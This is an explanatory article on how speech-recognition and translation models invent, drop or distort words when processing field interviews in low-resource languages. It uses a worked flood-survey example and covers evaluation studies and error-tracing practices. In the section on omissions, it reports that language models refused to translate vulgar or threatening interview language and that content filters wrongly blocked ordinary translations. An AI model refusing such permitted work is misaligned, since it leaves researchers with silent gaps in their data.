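# Invented text and translation errors when AI transcribes, translates and analyses interviews, and how field teams find them

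## From a recorded interview to a reported finding

Social researchers, survey organisations and aid programmes interview people in hundreds of languages and publish much of what they learn in English. Before publishing, they have to transcribe each interview, translate it, sort it by topic and choose passages to quote. AI models now do much of this work. One model turns the speech into text, another translates the text, and a large language model summarises it or codes it, which means labelling passages by topic or attitude so that researchers can count and compare them. The models are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, including adding sentences that nobody spoke, and people who read only the English result often have no way of noticing.

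These tools are now part of ordinary fieldwork. SurveyCTO, a data-collection platform popular with development researchers and aid organisations, puts a Transcribe button beside each recording and a Translate link beside each transcript. Academic teams choose and combine their own tools. *WHO guidelines on physical activity, sedentary behaviour, and sleep*, a study of Mongolian views on that guidance, used a Mongolian program called Chimege to transcribe interviews and Microsoft's Copilot to translate them, and a bilingual author checked both outputs. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) used aTrain, a free program built on OpenAI's speech model Whisper, and the transcripts were sent to the interviewees for approval. Newsrooms use similar tools. *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a research briefing from CNTI, describes a fact-checking system in Ghana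 and Nigeria that transcribes radio broadcasts in several local languages. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI*, by Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues (2026), describes a large project called the Socioscope, a study of food systems with 686 cases in 31 countries and some 1,430 hours of recordings. How far to use AI is still disputed. In *Clarifying the debate over AI in qualitative research*, written for the agricultural research network CGIAR, Berdou (2026) argues for small, targeted uses rather than a total ban or full automation.

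The risk of error is greatest in low-resource languages, which have little recorded speech and text for training models, even if many people speak them. Nigerian Pidgin has about 121 million speakers, yet NLLB-200, the translation model that *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) paired with a speech model, does not support it. According to CNTI, English makes up about half of all online content, and no other language makes up more than 6%. Speech models have quickly come to cover more languages, and the one in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) handles more than 1,600. But coverage tells a team little about accuracy, and people who could judge the accuracy can be hard to find. *WorldSpeech* (2026), a multilingual speech collection, looked for native or fluent speakers on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to compare recordings with transcripts, but found none for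 its lowest-resource languages.

An invented project will serve as the example from here on. A team has recorded 200 half-hour interviews in a low-resource language with households recovering from a flood. That makes 100 hours of audio, or 36,000 segments of ten seconds each (a segment is a short stretch of audio with its piece of transcript). The people who will write the report read only English. In one interview a woman describes the months after the flood. Her answer, put into English here, runs to forty words:

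> After the flood we stayed with my brother for two months. The committee did not give us seed that year. We planted late, on the lower field, and the children helped because my husband was working in the town then.

### What each step receives

The recording is already less than the interview. If she points at the lower field, the audio file has no trace of it.

The first model in the chain is a recogniser, which turns speech into text in the same language. It uses both the speech sounds in the recording and the word sequences that are probable given its training data. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, tested a recogniser on thirteen young British men in a quiet room and found that it sometimes produced a grammatical sentence that did not match the sounds in the recording. The three linguists who checked the transcripts could not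 make out 69 stretches of speech. The recogniser supplied wording for 57 of them and skipped the other twelve without marking the gaps, so a reader of the transcript could not tell which passages were clear and which were guesses.

Tone of voice is also lost at this step. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss among the limitations of translating from a transcript. If the woman says "the committee" with a sneer, the transcript has only the words. It may also not show who is speaking. SurveyCTO's transcripts do not distinguish between speakers, and Lahlou and colleagues found turns credited to the wrong person where interviewer and interviewee had similar voices. An interviewer's "so the committee gave you seed?" could end up as the woman's own statement.

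The translation model then receives only the transcript. Without the audio, it translates a wrong word that fits the sentence as if it were correct. Its English output lacks the original wording, including distinctions that English does not make. For instance, many languages have one "we" that includes the listener and another that does not.

The summarising or coding model often works from the English alone. In the Socioscope, a language model fills in a grid of what each organisation gives to its partners and gets from them, with supporting quotations. In the published grid for a Spanish cuttlefish project, all the quotations are in English. For the woman in the example, this step might produce a single label, "no aid received". Report writers work from labels, counts and a handful of quotations, and their readers see even less. *Providing English and native language quotes in qualitative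 research* objects to the usual practice of printing those quotations as if the participants had spoken fluent English.

Human transcribers and translators also lose some of what was said. Johnson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription techniques in qualitative research*, argue that a researcher's orientation shapes every transcript, and they use their own interview data to show how transcription problems can lead to inaccurate conclusions. But when humans do the work, one person often handles every step. For *Living in the shadows*, a study of Zimbabwean-Venda migrants in South Africa, a Tshivenda-speaking researcher conducted, transcribed and translated the interviews, and went back to the recording whenever the meaning was unclear. When separate models do the steps, nobody involved remembers the interview unless the team includes such a person. Researchers can also do the analysis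 before translating. In *Saudi mothers' experiences of caregiving within the care economy*, the researcher analysed the Arabic transcripts and translated only the quotations, which keeps translation errors out of the analysis.

### Cascade and direct speech translation

A recogniser followed by a separate translation model is called a cascade. *MCAT* (2025) gives Whisper followed by NLLB as an example. SurveyCTO's feature works the same way, since it translates from the transcript text. In direct speech translation, a single model turns foreign speech into English text. Whisper has a mode for this, and Meta's SeamlessM4T and general-purpose language models that accept audio, such as Google's Gemini, can also do it. A direct model can in principle use tone, and it doesn't translate from a separate recogniser's transcript, which may already contain wrong words.

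Which design gives better English seems to depend on the language and the age of the models. Papi and colleagues compared 22 systems on well-resourced languages and found cascades the most reliable overall, although the newest speech-capable language models matched or beat them in various settings. Maltais and colleagues found the opposite for three Nigerian languages. Bilingual raters scored spoken English translations of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá out of 100, giving a system built on Gemini 3.1 an average of 88 and a cascade an average of 66. The speakers were reading scripted sentences aloud, so neither score should be assumed to hold for interviews.

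A cascade leaves a source-language transcript, which any literate speaker of the language can check against the recording. Direct translation may leave only English text, in which case the checker has to be bilingual and listen to the recording. Some direct models can also produce a transcript on request, but it is a separate output, and an error in the translation may not appear in it.

### Kinds of error

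The table applies each term to the woman's sentence about seed, using English words throughout for convenience.

| Term | Meaning | "The committee did not give us seed that year" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented text (hallucination) | Output with no basis in the recording or source text | The same sentence, followed by "Thank you", where she only paused |
| Mishearing | A wrong word that sounds like the word spoken | "The committee did not give us feed that year" |
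| Omission | Speech or source text that is missing from the output | "The committee did give us seed that year" |
| Mistranslation | A wrong sense in English, from a correct transcript | "The committee did not lend us seed that year" |
| Meaning drift | A change of sense that builds up over several steps while the text stays fluent | "Gave no seed", then "gave no help", then "household received no aid" |

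Invented text, unlike a mishearing, doesn't resemble the sounds in the recording. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to English-language company earnings calls and mark any transcribed wording with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. The team deliberately chose difficult audio; the next section covers how often recognisers invent text. Much of the marked text was short and bland, and all seven recognisers invented "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". An invented "yeah" does little harm in an earnings call, but in an interview it can be read as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

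The speech recogniser that Harrington and colleagues tested turned "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, into "good monkey", which any reader would query. It also turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that", which a reader could easily miss. Just over a quarter of its substitutions changed the meaning but made sense in context and resembled the spoken words. From the published counts, that works out at about 210 errors in 65 minutes of speech, or about three a minute, many of them small. The audio was clear and in English, the language with the most training data. The recogniser also once dropped eleven seconds of speech, around fifty words.

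CNTI cites a mistranslation from English into Kiswahili, in which "street food" became "food of the road". A Kiswahili reader would probably notice the odd phrase and guess the original, but a team reading a smooth English translation has fewer odd phrases to alert it to an error.

Meaning drift is harder to trace to any one step. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English texts into other languages and back, up to a hundred times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the hundredth round, in the version translated through Thai, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation. The models were small and are now old, and no interview goes through a hundred rounds, so the second round is more relevant. After those four translations, "writing off" the car had become "causing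 damage", and its value had become "up to £50,000". In the flood interview, "household received no aid" is false in a similar way, because her brother took the family in for two months and the committee may have given them something other than seed.

### Word error rate

Developers usually report a recogniser's accuracy as its word error rate, or WER. They compare its output with a reference transcript, which people have made or corrected from the audio, and count the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the reference transcript,

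$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the woman's answer also has forty words in her own language, one of them meaning "not", and the recogniser omits only that word. One deletion in forty words gives a WER of 2.5%, and the transcript now has the committee handing out seed. In a language that marks negation inside the verb, the error would count as one substitution and give the same WER. Harrington and colleagues report that the best recognisers on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, have a WER of around 4.4%. The transcript of the woman's answer has a lower WER than that, even though it reverses her meaning.

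WER gives every word the same weight, however much an error changes the meaning. Harrington and colleagues give the example of "I was at home", for which the transcriptions "I was home" and "I was not at home" both score 25%. A low score doesn't rule out invented text either. Barański and colleagues found it in segments with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one word in sixteen. WER can also overstate the number of errors. *Omnilingual ASR* notes that spelling is often unstandardised in low-resource languages, and a word that the recogniser got right counts as an error if its spelling differs from the reference.

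### How a small change travels

Once the recogniser drops the "not", the error can reach the findings even if every later step works correctly. The translation model accurately renders "the committee did give us seed". The coding model labels the passage "received seed", which is correct for that text. The count of households with seed rises by one, and the mistaken passage can be quoted to support it. A closed survey question offers some protection, because software can reject an answer that is not on the list. Open-ended answers have no such list, as *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025) points out in its assessment of AI interviewers, so transcription errors in them are hard to correct.

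Oluka and Mashau named this inheritance of errors "cascading meaning loss" in *Preserving Participant Meaning in AI-Mediated Multilingual Qualitative Research* (F1000Research, 2026). They argue that researchers have mostly examined transcription, translation, coding and the editing of quotations separately, but a finding depends on the whole sequence, and changes that look acceptable in isolation become consequential once later decisions build on them. They name five linked mechanisms, and on a plain reading of the terms, all five could affect the woman's answer. Semantic compression shrinks "did not give us seed that year" to "no aid". Linguistic normalisation replaces her way of speaking with standard English. Category anchoring leads analysts to read the rest of her interview in light of the label once it exists. Evidentiary laundering gives a machine-made sentence the standing of testimony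 when it appears between quotation marks. Accountability diffusion means that neither the software vendor nor the translator nor the analyst answers for the result.

The article synthesises existing research, so it explains how such losses can build up but does not measure how often they do. Lahlou and colleagues report a modest real case in The Socioscope. A misspelled proper name appears under several spellings in the transcripts, so the anonymisation software tags several entities where there is only one.

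Fixing an error has to start at the step where it entered, but software can make this difficult. In SurveyCTO, nobody can edit or delete a saved transcript or translation. A reviewer can add a comment with the correction, but the export still includes the faulty text alongside it, so the analyst has to know which version to use.

Oluka and Mashau propose a "chain of custody", in which the team keeps every version of the source, logs each transformation with the model and prompt used, has people make the decisions on risky passages, and makes each claim traceable to its source. The Socioscope already does much of the record-keeping. It stores each speech turn with an identifier, start and end times, the original wording and the English translation. Lahlou and colleagues say the links back to the source have been used more than they expected. In the flood project, such a record would let the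 team trace the published count to one ten-second segment out of 36,000, where a speaker of the language could hear the "not".

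## How speech recognition writes words nobody said

A recogniser can get the woman's words wrong, as when it drops her "not", and it can also add sentences where she said nothing. It can add them because most current recognisers produce text one word at a time, with each new word depending partly on the words already written.

### One word at a time

OpenAI's Whisper, for example, has two parts. The encoder turns up to thirty seconds of sound into a long list of numbers, and the decoder writes the text. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the audio and the words so far, and it normally adds the most probable one. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It stops when an end marker becomes the most probable choice. For audio $a$ and words $w_1$ to $w_n$, the probability of the whole transcript is

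$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, a)$$

Suppose a woman says "the committee did not give us seed" and a lorry passes as she says "seed". Without the lorry, the system might give "seed" a probability of 95% (all figures here are made up). With the noise, the sound fits hundreds of words about equally well, so the ranking depends almost entirely on which words usually follow "did not give us". "Food" might get 30%, "money" 25% and "seed" 2%, so the system writes "food".

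*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the acoustic evidence is weak or absent, Whisper's decoder keeps writing fluent text because OpenAI trained it to. The decoder has no symbol for silence, so it can leave a silent clip blank only by outputting the end marker at the first step, and it is bad at stopping. OpenAI's *Model card* for Whisper similarly attributes invented text to combining next-word prediction with transcription.

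Researchers can partly see this happening inside a model. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) examined two language models that accept audio, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. Such models have hundreds of components called attention heads, whose weights show which parts of the input each new word draws on. For one head in Voxtral, the weights during a correct transcription form a diagonal line, with early words drawing on early audio and later words on later audio. When the model invents text, the line breaks up and the weights shift back to the opening moments of the clip, while the model keeps producing words. For Whisper, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) identified the three heads in each decoder layer that contributed most to invented text on audio without speech, and retrained only those heads, using noise paired with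 blank transcripts.

### Pauses

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside evaluation of Whisper. It used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive, in which 437 people in the United States talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The team cut nearly 40 hours of this speech into 13,140 roughly sentence-length segments and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, while correct text stayed the same. So they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the person had spoken, and checked those by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%, and in about 1% of all transcriptions across both runs. The method misses invented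 text that was identical in both runs, so the true figure was probably higher.

One participant described a father who would climb a tree and "bring little Fluffy down". One transcript of that sentence added "That's my daughter", and another added a sexual assault. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful: 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained text such as web links or thanks to viewers. The second group is probably the most worrying for a household survey, because a made-up daughter or illness looks like a real answer.

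Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the comparison group, and the gap remained when the team matched speakers on age, education and other traits. Pauses are a plausible cause. On average, 41% of the aphasia group's audio had no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others, and in a statistical model a larger voiceless share was associated with more invented text. But pauses can't fully explain the problem, because within the aphasia group, segments with invented text were only slightly more voiceless (42.4%) than segments without it (40.6%).

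When the team retried the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms produced none on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues took the problem to be specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test of the other services because the team had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser may well fail on different ones. Later work has found invented text in every recogniser it examined, including Nvidia's.

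### Silence and noise

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so researchers can identify invented words without a reference transcript. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper large-v3 more than 300,000 clips without speech, including silence, hiss, animals and machinery, and got words back for 40.3% of them. Clip length mattered more than the kind of sound. With a smaller set of sounds cut or joined to different lengths, the rate was 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds. Whisper also produced different text for the same sound at different lengths, so the words are not a mishearing of the sound.

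Their next experiment is closer to an interview. They took 80 short recordings of speech that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. The rate of detected invention or looping was 0.3% with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty seconds. Adding pure silence was nearly as bad as adding noise. Whisper processes audio in thirty-second windows, and the rate rose noticeably once a file was too long for one window. In an interview, a respondent who goes to look for a document can easily leave a thirty-second gap.

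Zolkepli got higher rates from the same version of Whisper, which wrote words for 62% of clips of room tone, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other speechless sounds. The clips and settings differed between the two tests; for instance, Zolkepli let Whisper identify the language, while Barański's team set it to English. A rate for "Whisper on silence" therefore means little without the settings. The rate also depends on the counting rule. If a stray full stop counts as output, Zolkepli's rate is 100% for all three kinds of audio.

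The simplest precaution is to run a voice activity detector, a small program that finds the stretches containing speech, and to send only those to the recogniser. In Barański's tests a good detector cut the share of affected files from 21.3% to 0.2%. Retraining the recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can also reduce invented text, but it can make the recogniser leave out real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose makers had added speechless audio to the training data. It wrote words on only 17% of the silent clips, but it also recovered only 41% of short phrases that people actually said, against 70% for standard Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli's own retraining used silent clips together with spoken examples of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The resulting model wrote words on 2% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the short phrases.

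### Stock phrases from the training data

The same phrases recur in invented text. In Barański's clips without speech, "thank you" made up a quarter of the invented output and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Whisper also produced "subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit line from a volunteer subtitling site. Such phrases come from the training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on internet audio and the transcripts that came with it, including video subtitles, which often contain text that nobody speaks. A model trained on many silent endings captioned "thanks for watching" will write the same phrase over other silences.

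Each language has its own stock phrases. Zolkepli collected 40,891 of them in 100 languages. An English reader will catch "thanks for watching" in an interview about a flood, but translation may turn the equivalent in another language into an unremarkable "thank you all".

The fault can also spread to other recognisers. Developers often build training data cheaply by running Whisper over unlabelled recordings, and Zolkepli lists Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper and the Nvidia models Canary and Parakeet among the results. They filter out the obvious inventions first. Zolkepli argues that this leaves the new model with clean examples but almost none in which the correct output is nothing, so it still has no way to learn when to stop. (Canary's developers did add speechless audio for this reason.)

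### Loops

The decoder takes its own earlier output as input, so a phrase that has just appeared twice can become the most likely continuation. Barański and colleagues give the example "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". Even closely related models differ in how prone they are to this. Zolkepli tested two versions of Whisper on recordings in which a speech unit repeats a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 wrote the right number of repeats, while the faster "turbo" version wrote eighteen times too many. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) traced much of Whisper's looping to the components that connect the text to the audio, and found that one of 640 attention heads was especially important.

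Loops are easy to see, but they can replace the rest of an answer. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) gave Whisper extra training on Malagasy for *WAXAL*, a collection of African speech. Afterwards, 87% of its test transcripts degenerated into stutters such as "ny ny ny ny" ("ny" is Malagasy for "the"). Google's Gemma 3n, given the same training data, reached a WER of 23%.

### The wrong language

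Multilingual recognisers have to identify the language being spoken, and they often get it wrong for low-resource languages. WAXAL includes transcribed speech in 19 languages, recorded as speakers described pictures in their own words. Before any extra training, Whisper large-v3 had an average word error rate (WER) of 122% on this speech. The rate can exceed 100% because words the model adds also count as errors.

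Diack and colleagues classed 51% of Whisper's transcripts of Amharic, which has its own script, as wrong script and 49% as hallucination. For Malagasy, they classed 77% as gibberish or unrelated content, some of it fluent. One speaker's description of a man in a black uniform became an English monologue beginning "Hello, my name is Lela". Another speaker began "Maro karazany ny zavamaniry", roughly "there are many kinds of plants", and Whisper produced a French speech by a woman called Marika Khazan. The name sounds like "maro karazany", so Whisper apparently matched a fragment of the real audio to French and the decoder generated the rest.

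Anyone who reads Malagasy would reject that transcript at once. But if no such reader checks it in a cascade, the translation model has little to change because the text is already in English, and the report writers could receive Lela's life story as if it were an interview.

Telling the model which language to expect doesn't always help. Diack and colleagues report that Gemma 3n frequently mixed Ethiopic, Tibetan and Telugu characters into its Akan transcripts, even though its instructions named the language and Akan uses the Latin alphabet. Extra training on Akan removed the foreign scripts in the examples they print and cut the word error rate from 93% to 35%. But some of the improved transcripts were fluent and wrong, and those errors are harder to notice than foreign characters. A description of women standing became one of women at a shop counter, and children became buildings.

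Switching between languages within a conversation causes a milder version of the problem. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) compared four existing recognisers and reported hallucination in 0.014% of standard English test samples but in 0.3% to 0.4% of mixed-language samples, more than twenty times the rate. All these rates are very low, perhaps because standard benchmarks are mostly clean, carefully cut speech.

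### Speech unlike the training data

Accents, specialist vocabulary and unusual recording conditions also weaken the link between sound and text. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 models on many kinds of English speech, using up to 1,000 clips of each kind. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with a reference transcript and decided whether it contained a hallucination. The table gives some of the results, with the share of clips containing a hallucination in the last three columns.

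| Speech | WER, Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T large | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% | 27.4% | 13.7% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% | 46.2% | 22.7% |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8% | 15.4% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Speech in homes | 32.4% | 15.8% | 34.6% | 18.6% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% | 62.3% | 19.6% |

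Atwany and colleagues also used the models' internal representations to measure how far each kind of speech was from the audiobooks. This distance correlated at 0.91 with the rise in hallucination. WER tracked hallucination less closely. Whisper had almost the same WER on medical consultations and court hearings, but its hallucination rate was more than three times as high on the court hearings.

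Atwany and colleagues note that models without a decoder like Whisper's, such as wav2vec 2.0, hallucinate little relative to their total errors. But the absolute figures matter more to a team choosing a tool, and on meetings wav2vec 2.0 hallucinated more than Whisper because it made so many more errors of every kind.

These rates probably include some mishearings. In one example that both GPT-4o mini and a human rater classed as hallucination, "probably I had asthma" was transcribed as "What about Erasmus?", but "asthma" and "Erasmus" sound alike. GPT-4o mini received only text, so it could not check the audio for such resemblances. It agreed with a human rater on 60% of a set of very poor transcripts, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%. The differences in rates between kinds of speech are more reliable than any single rate.

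### Difficult English, judged by ear

For HALAS, Barański and colleagues used human listeners instead of an automatic judge. They cut 119 hours of earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries, into 57,390 segments and ran seven recognisers on all of them (four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models). Then they ranked the segments by how much the seven transcripts disagreed and took candidates from the top of the list. Two annotators marked each transcript independently, and a third settled their differences. The final set has 3,611 segments.

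CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper tuned for word-for-word transcription, had the lowest rate of invented text, at 21.4% of these segments, and Whisper large-v2 had the highest, at 43.8%. A language model rated at least a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker meant. Automatic detectors of invented text do poorly on this material.

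These rates don't represent everyday use, as Barański and colleagues acknowledge. The segments were selected because recognisers disagreed on them, and recognisers disagree most where the audio is hardest, so the sample contains more failures than ordinary audio would. The published counts still allow a rough minimum for the whole collection. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 858 of the selected segments, so even if it invented none elsewhere, the rate over all 57,390 segments would be 1.5%, close to what Koenecke and colleagues found in very different recordings.

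A rate of that size sounds tolerable until it is applied to whole interviews. A half-hour interview has 180 ten-second segments. At 1.4% per segment, and assuming that errors fall independently, the chance of at least one invention is

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{180} \approx 0.92$$

This may be why people who check complete transcripts report such high figures. Fortune (2024) quoted a University of Michigan researcher who found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. If about 1.4% of segments contained invented text, the flood project would have about 500 affected segments among its 36,000.

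### Evidence closest to field interviews

In field recordings, unlike most test material, people talk freely, the microphone may lie on a table, and someone is usually moving about in the background. Zolkepli searched several speech collections for unmistakable failures, meaning long loops of repeated text or words transcribed where a detector found no voice. These failures appeared in 0.01% of clips of carefully prepared read speech and in 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded at a distance.

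*InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a survey interview. It uses recordings of 27 German survey interviews held in virtual reality, with a headset for each person, so each recording has long silences while the other person talks. Of the nine systems compared, WhisperX had the lowest WER, at 8.0%. It uses a voice activity detector to find the speech, then runs Whisper large-v3 on it. But the systems made disproportionately many errors on numbers and on short answers to closed questions, which are often the data a survey is meant to collect.

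Telephone calls between people who know each other are another reasonable stand-in for interviews. Waldendorf and colleagues estimated that Qwen-2-Audio hallucinated in 20.6% of segments from such calls and Voxtral in 15.8%, against 1.1% for both on English speeches in the European Parliament. They labelled segments with an automatic rule based on word error rate (WER) and a score for change of meaning. They had calibrated the rule on parliamentary speech, where the segments it flagged were nearly always real hallucinations, but it missed more than half of the real cases. On phone calls, where ordinary errors are common, it may also flag bad mishearings. The difference between 1% and 20% is too large to dismiss, but the 20% figure is uncertain.

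Human transcribers also make mistakes. *A comparative assessment of AI and manual transcription quality in health data*, from New Zealand, compared three transcripts of one 21-minute interview. The participant, who worked with Muslims in Christchurch after the mosque attacks, spoke English as a second language and used Arabic religious terms. Researchers who knew the community corrected the transcripts against the audio and counted 17 errors by a professional transcriber, 84 by the program Otter.ai and 16 by another program, Avidnote. The transcriber missed words such as "Masjid" (mosque) and part of a sentence about the participant's degree, but got the Māori words right, which both programs transcribed poorly. Of Otter.ai's errors, 23 were in punctuation, and the researchers did not count invented text separately. Because the study also used only one recording, its result is a better reason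 to choose a tool carefully than to rank people and machines in general.

None of these studies had listeners count invented text in free-flowing interviews in a low-resource language. *InterView-C* is in German, and the phone calls and the New Zealand interview are in English. WAXAL covers spontaneous speech in low-resource languages, but its speakers describe pictures, and for its retrained Whisper models "hallucination" means a WER above 90%, which mixes invented text with very bad mishearing. *WaxalNet* (2026) also tests recognisers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, with native-speaker volunteers reviewing the output, but it does not test interviews with flood survivors at home. The flood team therefore has no published rate of invented text for its own language and recording conditions.

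## How meaning changes in translation into English

Even if the speech recogniser gets every word of the woman's answer right, the translation model can still change what she said. An English reader will often miss the change, because a model that has learned little of her language can still write fluent English.

### Good English from a poorly understood source

A translation model writes one word at a time, as Whisper does. Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, helps to show how this goes wrong. For a source sentence $s$ and a possible English translation $e$,

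$$P(e \mid s) \propto P(e) \times P(s \mid e)$$

$P(e)$ is how likely the sentence is in English, and $P(s \mid e)$ is how well it accounts for the source. Translation models don't calculate the two separately, but they need to learn both from examples, and their training data contains far more English than Sinhala or Dinka. If a model can't tell which of a thousand English sentences fits the source best, $P(s \mid e)$ is about the same for all of them, and the model outputs the most ordinary one.

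Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, describe how a model translating from Sinhala can assign a high probability to an English sentence while making almost no use of the Sinhala. That probability is then a poor guide to whether the translation is accurate, because it largely reflects how natural the English is.

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that translation into English scores better than translation out of it for nearly every language tested. But higher scores don't make the remaining errors easier to spot. *M^2PO* (2025) notes that fluent output tends to hide both inventions and omissions.

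### Invented text

Bansal and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several GPT, Gemini and Claude models on written sentences about the pandemic in 36 languages. Translations from Dinka and Kanuri were the worst. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turned a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion. The same model kept the date and the testing from a Dinka sentence about drive-in virus tests, but added that the people "were all remembered in prayer".

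The short medical conversations are the part of the test material most like an interview. In Dinka and Kanuri, the models invented text most often in these conversations, and in many cases they invented the output for the whole set.

Many of the inventions were religious. GPT-4o turned the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" into "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." A likely reason is that religious texts make up much of the translated material in small languages, so models may insert prayer much as Whisper inserts "thanks for watching." *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) found religious content in 32% of a sample of web-collected Fongbe sentence pairs.

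Human raters scored samples of the English output for four languages. They found critical errors, such as incomprehensible or misleading text, in about 7% of Gemini's sentences from Lingala and Eritrean Tigrinya, and in no more than 2.4% from Hindi. For Dinka, the four raters put the share between 38% and 60%. At a rate of 7%, if errors fall independently, one in five answers as long as the woman's three sentences would contain a critical error.

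Less drastic errors may be more dangerous, because the English stays on topic. Translating from Fulfulde, Gemini repeatedly wrote "frog" where the reference had "fever", which a reader would at least question. In Oromo, a language with better results, GPT-5.4 correctly reported a study of which animals the virus could multiply in, but changed pigs and ducks to sheep and donkeys, and nothing in the English would alert a reader. In a survey of livestock lost to a flood, the same error would put the wrong animals in the results tables.

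### Invention and legitimate expansion

Good translators also add words. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, tried to separate the two for a commercial translation service, using mostly translations out of English. They sort additions by how far they depart from the source:

- loops of repeated words
- text wholly or almost wholly unrelated to the source, including refusals to translate
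- a correct translation with an extra chunk, such as "Certainly!" and an introduction
- a fluent, largely correct translation with a couple of plausible extra words

Details added in translation are the hardest errors to find. One English sentence warned of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming the country, but the Dutch translation named North Korea. An Italian translation changed a hotel's view of the sea to a "breathtaking" view.

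But other additions helped the reader. The models expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales", replaced the British "A&E" with the Italian term for an emergency department, and turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner". Translators call this explicitation, which means stating what the source only implies.

The difference often depends on context outside the sentence. "North Korea" would be a fair expansion if the previous sentence had named the country, and "Al's shop" would be an invention if Al ran a bar. In the flood interview, a translation might turn "the committee" into "the village relief committee". That helps if the woman named the committee a minute earlier, but a model that receives one segment at a time doesn't have her earlier words, so the addition is a guess. Research interviews also need a stricter standard than brochures or news, since an analyst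 may care about what a respondent left unsaid. Human translators can put added words in square brackets, which makes the meaning clear while showing what the respondent didn't say.

A translation that clarifies one phrase can still be wrong elsewhere in the sentence. Vasileva and Sim print an Italian translation that helpfully spells out "DOJ" as the Department of Justice, but in the same passage turns "advocates", meaning campaigners, into *avvocati* (lawyers).

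### Omissions, refusals and untranslated text

A translation can omit part of the meaning and still be a complete and sensible English sentence. One of the Lingala test sentences was about the need for digital surveillance to avoid worsening discrimination and marginalisation. Gemini translated this as a statement that computer-based monitoring should not be done "with malice toward others", without mentioning discrimination or marginalisation. Bansal and colleagues class this as simplification of technical terms, but a researcher coding interviews for mentions of discrimination would miss the passage.

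Sometimes the model returns no translation. OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked some of the pandemic translations, and Vasileva and Sim found language models refusing to translate vulgar or threatening language, which interviews about violence or abuse are likely to contain. An English reader will recognise a refusal, but may mistake a blank for a silence in a file of 36,000 segments.

Untranslated output is also easy to recognise. SeamlessM4T, which does not officially support Hausa, often left Hausa words in its English output or repeated words. These errors do little harm if someone reads the output before it goes to the coding model.

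### Person, gender, number and time

English grammar requires information that other languages leave to context. In the Indonesian sentence *Dia membantu anak saya*, *dia* can mean "he" or "she", *membantu* can mean "helps" or "helped", and *anak saya* can mean "my child" or "my children". The sentence therefore has at least eight grammatical English translations, and the model has to choose one. A human translator who was at the interview would usually know which one the speaker meant.

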